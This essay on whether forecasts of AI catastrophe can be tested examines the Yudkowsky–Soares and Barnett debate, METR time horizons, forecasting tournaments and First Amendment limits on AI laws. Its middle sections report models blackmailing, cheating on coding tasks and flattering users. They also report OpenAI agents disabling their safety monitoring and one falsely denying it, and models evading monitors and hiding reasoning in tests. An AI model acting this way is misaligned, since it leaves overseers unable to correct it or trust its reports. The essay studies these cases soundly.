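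A precise definition can make a forecast easier to test but less useful. On the forecasting site Metaculus, users' combined forecast was a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The forecast was testable because the question defined intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, agreed with the forecast but thought the definition too weak for it to mean much for policy.

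Researchers can test the claim about AI systems' aims only indirectly, by checking whether today's systems do things nobody asked for or by watching how a model behaves in a staged situation. Much more capable systems might behave better or worse than the ones tested.

The claim that people will fail to correct AI systems can also be tested indirectly, for example by measuring how often a monitor catches a model that misbehaves in a simulated network. A direct test would require giving a system that can outwit its overseers a real chance to escape, which could cause the predicted catastrophe.

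The claim that the result would be catastrophic is mostly untestable in practice. Investigators can study the damage from small failures, but no feasible study would show whether a large one would kill everybody.

Evidence about one claim has a limited effect on the whole forecast. Suppose someone who multiplies probabilities as Tokson does gives the four claims 50%, 30%, 20% and 50%, for a total of 1.5%. If new evidence raises the probability of the required capability from 50% to 95%, the total rises to about 2.9%, and even certainty would only double it. Someone who raised that probability from 5% to 95% would have to multiply their total by 19. Both increases could be larger if fast progress also leaves people less time to fix the systems' aims.

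### "Functionally unfalsifiable"

The best-known recent complaint that nobody can test such forecasts is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), by the founders of the AI company Mechanize. It replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI trained by anything like present methods will have preferences very different from ours, and that once it is more powerful than humans it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. They compare training to evolution, which shaped humans to spread their genes but left them with other preferences, such as a liking for ice cream.

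Barnett and colleagues think a forecast is credible only if it follows from a theory that has evidence behind it. They say it would be unreasonable to demand direct evidence of a hostile superintelligence, but they call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes "no testable predictions about earlier systems."

The book's online appendix lists six kinds of AI misbehavior, including a model that resorted to blackmail, a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks and a chatbot that became extremely flattering after an update. Yudkowsky and Soares write that this is just what their theory predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behavior is rare, and human rather than alien. They add that the theory "would most naturally predict" AI plotting to kill everyone, yet the millions of people who use AI every day almost never catch it doing so.

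These answers are hard to reconcile with the charge that the theory can't be tested. If friendly behavior counts against the theory, the theory is testable, and the real complaint is that it has failed its tests. Barnett and colleagues have a better argument, which Popper also made against Marxists, about how a theory's supporters handle new evidence. Barnett and colleagues say Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or that models this capable would be easy to make friendly, and later maintained that their theory had always been compatible with both.

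Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers trained the models repeatedly until they acted friendly, so the behavior is "just not very much evidence" about what is going on inside. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same about a coworker who brings cookies to the office and might be planning to poison everyone. The comparison is not quite fair, because nobody trained the coworker to bring cookies. But the models' good behavior is still some evidence. Suppose the theory that models have alien aims implies that a model will behave well in 98% of checks, and the rival theory implies 99.9%. One good result then favors the rival theory by only 1.02 to 1, while one bad result favors the alien-aims theory by 20 to 1. A hundred good results would favor the rival theory by about 7 to 1 if they were independent, but they aren't, because the same training produced all of them.

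Whether an AI's aims are alien may also matter less than either side supposes. One reader of the essay pointed out that a human who became superintelligent would be dangerous too, because people's preferences already conflict.

Another reader defended the forecast by arguing that some dangerous behavior will not appear until systems are very capable. For example, researchers will not catch a model deceiving its trainers if it is unable to deceive them. And if researchers set up a test in which a model does deceive someone, skeptics tend to dismiss the test as artificial. This is a fair defense of the theory, but if early systems are such weak evidence about later ones, supporters cannot rely heavily on the list of misbehavior either.

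Whether a forecast of AI catastrophe can be tested depends largely on how suddenly AI becomes dangerous, which is itself part of the forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers will have only one try, because every method of control has to be in place before an AI is strong enough to defeat it. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but not others. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut off but cannot take over the world. They also point out that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, noticed problems and fixed them. If they are right, people can test the forecast during the middle period and repair mistakes, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the decisive test will come too late for anyone to use the result.

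### The opposite forecast

None of this shows that the forecast is false. If a claim is hard to check, so is its denial, and because one of them must be true, being hard to check can't make both unlikely.

The forecast that AI will never cause a catastrophe is no easier to prove than the claim that a dam will never fail. More specific reassurances often have no date. For example, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, computer scientist Newport (2026) responded to warnings from Anthropic employees by asserting that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. He wrote that nobody knows how to build it or whether it is even possible, and that if it is, "many, many key technical innovations" stand in the way.

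A superintelligent system from either company would refute Newport's main claim. But he did not list the missing innovations, so nobody can check how many of them AI companies have already made. And if nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible, it is hard to see how anyone could know it is far away. Newport is as confident as Yudkowsky and Soares, and a legislature should ask all three what they would expect to see next year if they were wrong.

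### Are the probabilities worth anything?

Many forecasters avoid this overconfidence by giving a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay Tokson was answering, think these probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy and "in fact highly misleading."

A forecaster might justify a probability of AI catastrophe to a skeptic in three ways. The first is to count similar events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. The second is to calculate the probability from a trusted model. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. The risk from AI, however, depends on technical progress and government decisions that nobody knows how to model. The third way is to rely on judgment, which a skeptic can assess only by the forecaster's track record.

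Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record cannot reveal whether they exaggerate rare dangers. They compare a perfect forecaster with one who is perfect except for never giving a probability below 1%, and calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better Brier score. The figure is so large partly because they assume the two forecasters answer different questions, so chance differences between the questions obscure the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, the number would fall to roughly 100,000. No forecaster has answered that many, so their argument still holds.

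They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They admit there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, but decline to discuss them because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. This resembles the rule in *Brown*, where the state bore the risk of uncertainty. It's a defensible rule for deciding who should win when nobody knows, but it doesn't help determine whether the estimates are too high.

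The essay also says that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader objected that if no one can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident about which policies would raise it. This objection does not apply to the essay's other advice, which is to choose policies that help across a wide range of possible risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since set out a broader position in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They accept that AI may be as transformative as electricity but reject the picture of it as something like a separate species. They restate this thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), which also announces a book for 2027. Even the 2024 essay recommends some forecasts about AI, namely forecasts of milestones such as test results and effects on jobs, because those events will happen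 often enough to show who is good at predicting them.

### A tournament for forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 attempt to get better forecasts of dangers to humanity. For four months, 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters," people with excellent records on short-range questions, made predictions. The organizers rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

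The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance at 12% or more and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less, while three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Months of argument changed few minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others.

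By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to the results AI systems achieved, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
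| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The olympiad result alone favors the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, or nearly 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four results, which gives about 65 to 1, would overstate the evidence for the experts. The same surge of progress in language models lay behind all four results, so someone who underestimated it would have missed on all of them.

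The institute's data do not show that the experts are also more likely to be right about extinction. Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. All correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risk were close to zero. The AI results give some reason to distrust superforecasters who thought extinction unlikely because they expected AI to progress slowly, but no reason to distrust those who expected powerful AI to be controllable.

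Accuracy on short-range questions was a modest achievement, because individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

More questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that "artificial general intelligence" exists. Naming a judge deals with the vagueness of the term. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he will have affirmed it, and the experts 9%.

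In another study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed even more. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. Such a question commits both sides to revising their estimates whichever way it is answered. Suppose a concerned forecaster at 20% thinks a warning sign has a 30% chance of appearing and would raise their estimate to 34%. They must then lower it to 14% if the sign doesn't appear, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 20%. A forecaster who would raise their estimate if the sign appeared, but wouldn't lower it otherwise, is not treating the sign as evidence.

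### What AI systems can now do

The most cited measure of capability is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the time humans need for tasks on which METR expects the model to succeed 50% of the time. The horizon does not measure how long the model can work by itself.

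In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers a program can check. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

The trend is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in those task times could put the horizons off by more than a factor of two in either direction. Equal proportional increases in the horizon also may not represent equal progress. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take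 people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Predictions on this scale are hard to score, as one forecaster's experience shows. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* recounts a prediction, made when the best measured horizon was about five hours, that it would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. A model released soon afterwards reached about 12, and the forecaster concluded that the prediction had been too low. METR's later figure of 27 hours is close to the prediction, but it comes from different tasks.

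Tasks with checkable answers are also the ones developers can most easily train models to do. METR included some tasks that require judgment, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests and said the results did not surprise him.

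*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's work were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. METR has warned that real work is messier than a test. These data are a good reason not to assume that an AI with a 27-hour horizon can replace a researcher for 27 hours, but they do not show that progress has stopped.

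The forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027 relies on a different study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on confidential information from the company. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and METR says much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. A legislature that relied on the estimate would be trusting METR's judgment, because it could not examine that evidence itself.

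Even with all the evidence, the estimate would not establish that AI will improve itself into superintelligence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took it as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Better models supply more research labor, but researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a shortage of it could still slow them down. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, similarly distinguishes the direction AI is heading from how fast and how far it will go. METR's results are good evidence about the direction but weaker evidence about how far AI will go.

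All of this evidence supports the claim about capability, which makes it harder to dismiss the danger on the ground that AI is not advanced enough, as Kogan did in early 2025. It does not show what the systems aim to do, because a model that can do 27 hours of work may still do exactly what its developers want.

The capability link is also becoming more expensive to test. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, just timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

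### Whether people can still catch them

People must notice that something is wrong with an AI system before they can correct it. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues. The paper draws on interviews with 25 experts and forecasts that it will become harder to audit AI systems, monitor them and investigate incidents.

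The institute then checked its forecast against new models. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make oversight possible were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated." Monitors often read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. According to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), recent models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what it reveals when testers ask them to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated environments, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier ones did.

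This is the kind of evidence Barnett and colleagues asked for. The institute made a prediction about existing technology, and the prediction could have failed within months. The evidence would be more persuasive if someone other than the institute had judged the result.

The results support the claim that people may fail to correct AI systems. They do not show that any system would try to avoid correction without being told to, because the testers told the models to escape.

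### What the incidents add

Evidence about an AI system's aims has to come from cases in which nobody told it to misbehave, and there were several in 2026. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October. The best known is the security incident at the AI company Hugging Face, which Sinha names as one cause of that September's debate about safety. The AI Security Institute also had an incident during its own testing.

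Two cases that OpenAI described later in October are most directly relevant to the chain. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said this might be a "benign" excess of persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

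The incidents show that agents sometimes do what their makers did not intend, including interfering with oversight. It is less clear whether the incidents also show unintended aims. An agent that disables a monitor to finish its assigned job is pursuing the aim its user wanted, but in a bad way. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires more than this, because it depends on aims that would persist in other situations and conflict with human survival. Investigators could look for such aims by checking whether an agent still interferes with monitoring when that does not help with its task.

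The incidents weaken one part of the case against the forecast. Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the most plausible risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and cheating. By that standard, the incidents make interference with oversight a plausible risk too.

It is harder to say how common such behavior is, because nineteen cases mean little without the number of tasks that agents carried out, and OpenAI can publish only the cases that somebody noticed. If monitoring is getting weaker, as the institute found, a falling count could mean that agents are behaving better or that they are harder to catch. Some laws now try to supply the missing data by requiring companies to report incidents.

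These cases do not test whether a loss of control would be catastrophic. People discovered the misbehavior and were able to report it. Both sides would expect that outcome when systems are not yet powerful enough to prevent it.

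## Whether limits on AI restrict a constitutional right

METR's measurements and OpenAI's incident reports would easily support a law under rational-basis review. Under *Beach*, the government would not have to present them. Under strict scrutiny, a state would have to prove an actual problem, and the same evidence might be too weak because it is about what AI systems can do and sometimes do. Whether an AI law survives may therefore depend on whether it burdens a protected right.

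The right in question is nearly always free speech. Mark and Scher call due process concerns about a licensing system for AI "negligible." Whether a limit on AI restricts free speech depends on which activity the law limits.

### Training a model

A company trains a large model by running thousands of chips for weeks or months. A cap on the computing power it may use restricts an industrial process, whatever people later do with the model. Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment does not cover hardware at all. If courts agree, they will apply rational-basis review, under which a forecast of harm is enough to justify the cap.

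Bartholdi, of the think tank TechFreedom, argues that companies make editorial choices when they select training data and decide what to train a model to do. A law against training on certain books would plainly interfere with those choices, but a cap on computing power would not, although it might limit how well a company could carry them out.

A 1983 decision gives the companies some support. Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that newspapers used but exempted the first $100,000 a year, so only a few large publishers paid. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the tax because it singled out the press, and a handful of newspapers within it. A cap that only the biggest AI developers would reach looks similar. But Minnesota wanted only revenue, which it could have raised by taxing businesses generally. If the danger from a model grows with its size, that would explain why a law covers only the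 largest models.

### Publishing weights and research

Training produces a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the downloaded copies.

People who think the First Amendment protects weights usually start with encryption. In the 1990s the U.S. government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a license to export it. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish and discuss Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as an academic project. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeals judges held that the license was a prior restraint. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) quotes the judges' reasoning that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that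 people write and read, "in much the same way that mathematicians use equations." The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing, so the opinion is not binding precedent.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which is still good law, a different appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it called for only intermediate scrutiny because the export rules regulated what the code does. Courts have since upheld restrictions on programs that break copy protection and on files for making untraceable guns. The fact that code is speech is therefore little help to a challenger when the government regulates a program's function, though the government still has to show that the harm is real.

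Mark and Scher think courts are more likely to protect training algorithms than the weights that training produces. Engineers write the algorithms, argue about them and learn them in graduate courses, but no one writes the weights or can read them.

A model's weights can't be denied protection as speech only because people can't read them. Nobody can read the numbers in a music file, yet a ban on sharing the file of a protest song would restrict speech, because anyone who plays it hears the song. But the songwriter meant to convey that song, while a model's weights can produce almost anything, so whether the weights are protected depends partly on whether their outputs are.

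Lawfare's 2024 article *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, about a California bill that the governor later vetoed, argues that courts should apply at most intermediate scrutiny to both. It compares rules that keep unsafe models off the market to a ban on fires in a dry year, which would be valid even if it temporarily stopped protesters from burning effigies.

A ban on publishing AI research is much harder to defend, because it would probably have to meet the Pentagon Papers standard. Mark and Scher concede that commercial research might get weaker protection than academic work. Still, a legislature could probably ban companies from running a dangerous algorithm more easily than it could ban people from describing one.

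### What a model produces

Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that when a chatbot answers a question, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. The chatbot has no constitutional rights. The company did not mean to convey the answer, because it built a system that can express nearly anything, including opinions its engineers reject. Nor did the user, since people ask chatbots for things they had not already thought of. Salib, who advises the Center for AI Safety, compares the company to a parent, whose child's words are not the parent's own.

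Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, are inclined to think that the First Amendment protects AI programs' answers. They rely partly on the rights of the people who create the programs, but more on the rights of users, who receive the output and use it in their own speech.

Bartholdi develops the point about listeners with *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law that let the Post Office hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court relied on the rights of the addressee, not those of the publisher in China. Bartholdi adds that the government cannot avoid the problem by regulating the source. In 1959 the Court struck down a Los Angeles law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them, because booksellers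 would stock fewer books and leave the public with less to read.

Salib accepts that people have a protected interest in listening to AI. He thinks this interest gets weaker protection, as loudspeakers and other tools of speech do, and that courts should therefore apply intermediate scrutiny or a more lenient test. Atkinson and colleagues go further and argue that if AI outputs are not speech, users generally have little or no speech right to receive them.

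The dispute is therefore about whether a listener's right is as strong when there is no human speaker. *Lamont* helps Bartholdi, because the Court protected listeners from a burden as small as mailing a card. But people wrote the propaganda in that case and meant something by it. The Supreme Court has not decided whether listeners have the same protection when no person wrote or meant the words.

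The argument from the company's editorial choices is weaker, at least for safety rules. Suppose a company trains its model to refuse questions about biological weapons and a user tricks it into answering. The company can hardly call the answer an editorial choice, because it tried to prevent such answers.

Both sides would consider a law that stopped chatbots from criticizing the government unconstitutional. They disagree about rules such as a ban on giving instructions for a biological weapon. That ban singles out a subject, so if the outputs are protected speech, it would generally face strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher warn that courts might even treat a mandatory safety test as content-based, because testers judge a model by the text it produces. A state could reply that it is regulating dangerous conduct, but Colorado lost in *Chiles* after making a similar argument about conversion therapy.

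An AI agent that breaks into a company's network uses text commands, but it isn't communicating with anyone, and a law against the break-in deprives no listener of information. Forecasts that AI will escape human control are mostly about what agents will do, so laws aimed at that danger may be easier to defend than laws about what chatbots tell people.

### What courts have decided so far

Judges have ruled on several AI disputes since 2025, though none of those described here involved a law against catastrophe.

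*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) concerned a harm that had already happened. A mother sued after her teenage son, who had been talking with a chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character, took his own life. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage," as Reason reported. But she held that the company could assert its users' right to receive that output, according to AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. The case settled, so no appeals court had to reconcile the two positions.

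Bartholdi criticizes Conway for requiring a human "expressive choice" behind the output, an idea he also attributes to Justice Amy Coney Barrett. If a majority of the Supreme Court adopted this requirement, Salib's position would be much stronger.

The harm was mostly predicted in *Kohls v Bonta* (2025), a challenge to a California law against deceptive AI-generated content about elections. California could point to one real incident, recounted by AEI, a think tank, in which robocalls imitating President Biden urged New Hampshire voters to stay away from the polls in the 2024 primary. Judge John Mendez accepted that deepfakes "arguably pose significant risks to electoral integrity" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025) and that the state had a compelling interest in preventing them. But he struck the law down because it restricted speech based on its content and California had not chosen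 the least restrictive means, so better evidence for the forecast would probably not have saved it.

Mendez also struck down a companion law about online platforms, but because it conflicted with a federal statute rather than with the Constitution's protection of speech. Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025) reports that the statute was Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for most of what their users post.

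Montana lost a similar case in September 2026, when a federal judge blocked its ban on undisclosed AI in political advertisements (Charles, 2026, *Judge Blocks Montana From Enforcing This Law Against AI Deepfakes*). But Minnesota is still enforcing a 2023 ban on deepfakes meant to influence elections, which a federal appeals court refused to block in February 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, explains that one challenger, Christopher Kohls, had labeled his video a parody and lacked standing. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the other, a state legislator, had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction. The court therefore did not need to decide whether the predicted harm to elections justified the law.

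Delay also mattered in *xAI v. Ellison* (2026), but there the harm was clearly present. Minnesota had banned companies from letting users make realistic fake nude images of identifiable people, with penalties of up to $500,000. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, cites an estimate that Grok, the AI tool made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI waited nearly three months after the law passed to sue, and did so five days before it took effect.

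On September 4 the trial judge refused to suspend the law, reasoning that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have sued sooner. He called the harm from the images "undisputed," but AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its First Amendment claim. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that on October 2 an appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals. The one-sentence order gave no reasons.

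The appeal was still pending in November. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, thinks the appeal may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable. The Supreme Court answered a similar question for booksellers in 1959. Even proof of a present harm may therefore not justify a law that penalizes companies that did not know what their users were making.

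### Making companies disclose risks

A state that cannot easily restrict AI may prefer to make companies publish information about it, but a law that compels speech also burdens speech. xAI has challenged a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) reports that in March a judge refused to block the law, but applied a form of intermediate scrutiny and warned that xAI might eventually win. The company has appealed.

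Courts are most lenient toward laws that make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. They have rejected mandatory cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and the chemical acrylamide because scientists disagreed about the risk. A state that made AI companies warn of a possible catastrophe would face the same objection, since the uncertainty that makes the forecast hard to verify also makes the warning controversial. A requirement to publish the results of tests the companies had already run would be easier to defend.

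A federal appeals court also blocked a California law that required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children, because the law forced companies to give opinions on what was harmful. California and New York now require the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce severe risks. A court could treat those reports as facts about a product or as compelled opinions.

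### A right to compute

A state can also require more proof from its own government than the Constitution does. Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, requires government restrictions on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary" and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This standard is close to strict scrutiny, and it applies even if the computing has nothing to do with speech. Montana would therefore need a great deal of evidence to justify a cap on AI training that might require none elsewhere.

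The act allows some precaution, since it requires a risk management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure, even if no accident has happened. Because it is an ordinary statute, a later Montana legislature can repeal it or make an exception. It also does not bind Congress. New Hampshire legislators proposed putting a similar right in their state constitution, where it would be much harder to override.

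The table gives the most likely treatment of each activity under the U.S. Constitution, except in the last row. The answer for outputs is the least certain.

| Activity the law restricts or requires | Likely level of review | Proof required |
|---|---|---|
| Training above a set amount of computing power | Rational basis, or intermediate if courts see a burden on speech | None, or reasonable inferences from substantial evidence |
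| Publishing weights | Intermediate at most | A real harm, which the government may infer from substantial evidence |
| Publishing research or algorithms | Prior restraint | Damage that is nearly certain, direct, immediate and irreparable |
| Outputs on a particular subject | Strict if they are protected speech, otherwise intermediate or lower | An actual problem and no less restrictive solution, or reasonable inferences |
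| Break-ins and similar acts by AI agents | Rational basis | None |
| Disclosure by AI companies | Lenient for uncontroversial facts, up to strict for opinions | A reasonable link to the law's purpose, up to proof of an actual problem |
| Computing in Montana, under state law | Close to strict | A restriction that is demonstrably necessary |

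## How AI laws draw the line

A legislature that accepts a forecast of AI catastrophe has to choose a trigger, a measurable fact that brings a person or system under the law today, because an inspector cannot verify that a system will cause a catastrophe before it does. OSHA's limit on benzene was such a trigger. An inspector could measure the benzene in a factory's air but could not tell from that how many workers it would harm. Under AI laws, an auditor can likewise confirm how much computing power a company used to train a model, but people can still disagree completely about whether such models are dangerous.

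Legislators often have to choose between a trigger that people can check and one that matches the danger. If a park bans "dangerous dogs," the rule is vague, because owners can't tell whether it covers their dogs. If the park bans dogs over 40 kilograms instead, anyone with a scale can apply the rule. But it is over-inclusive, because it keeps out placid Newfoundlands, and under-inclusive, because it lets in vicious terriers.

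American courts care about all of these faults. A criminal law can be unconstitutional if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, even if it has nothing to do with speech. In *Brown*, Justice Scalia concluded that California did not believe its own forecast, partly because the state had not restricted cartoons that had the same measured effects as violent games.

How accurate a trigger needs to be depends on what the law makes people do. Suppose a trigger covers 50 models, two of which are dangerous. If the law requires a safety report that costs $1 million per model, developers will spend $48 million on reports about harmless models, which may be a fair price for learning about the other two. If the law instead bans all 50, and each harmless model is worth $1 billion to the public, banning the harmless ones costs the public $48 billion.

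### Counting operations

The most common trigger in AI laws is the number of arithmetic operations a company uses to train a model. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 8,000 years to perform 10^26 of them, so finishing in three months would take about 32,000 chips. A project of that size is hard to hide, and the company can estimate the number of operations before it starts.

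The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can change the threshold or add a smaller model to the list. The forum post *Most “AGI ban” proposals define AGI by outcome* criticizes proposals to ban any AI that might lead to human extinction. Its author concedes in the comments that a compute threshold is "imperfect and bypassable" but thinks regulators could at least apply one.

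California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut such a model down completely, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm," such as $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The drafters knew that the threshold would become outdated, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed letting a new state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027.

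The threshold becomes outdated because engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks the industry, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models was halving roughly every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations would take an eighth as many two years later, or 1.25 × 10^25. A company could then build an equally capable model without coming under the law. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, or let a model reason for longer when answering, which adds nothing to the count of training operations.

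A fixed threshold also becomes over-inclusive as chips get cheaper. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the European threshold, and none of them had caused a catastrophe. That is weak evidence of safety, since by the 3/n rule 30 cases without a catastrophe rule out only a risk above about 10% per model, and these cases are not independent. But the 10^25 threshold has no known connection to catastrophe. It roughly matched the training compute of the largest models that existed when the EU chose it.

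Bad triggers can also spread because drafters borrow from one another. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026), a handbook for people who write AI bills, arranges existing definitions in a family tree that starts with a few originals.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that it covered both too little and too much. He wrote that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. It would also apply strict standards to even the most basic functions if a large model performed them. He agreed that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

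### Putting a figure on catastrophe

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. The state senate had passed an earlier version 37–0. The law uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and differs mainly in requiring much less of developers. Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then do what they published, but the law does not forbid them to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Newsom evidently found a crude trigger acceptable when a mistake would restrict developers less.

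SB 53 also defines the catastrophic risks it is meant to prevent. These are foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, launching a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's control.

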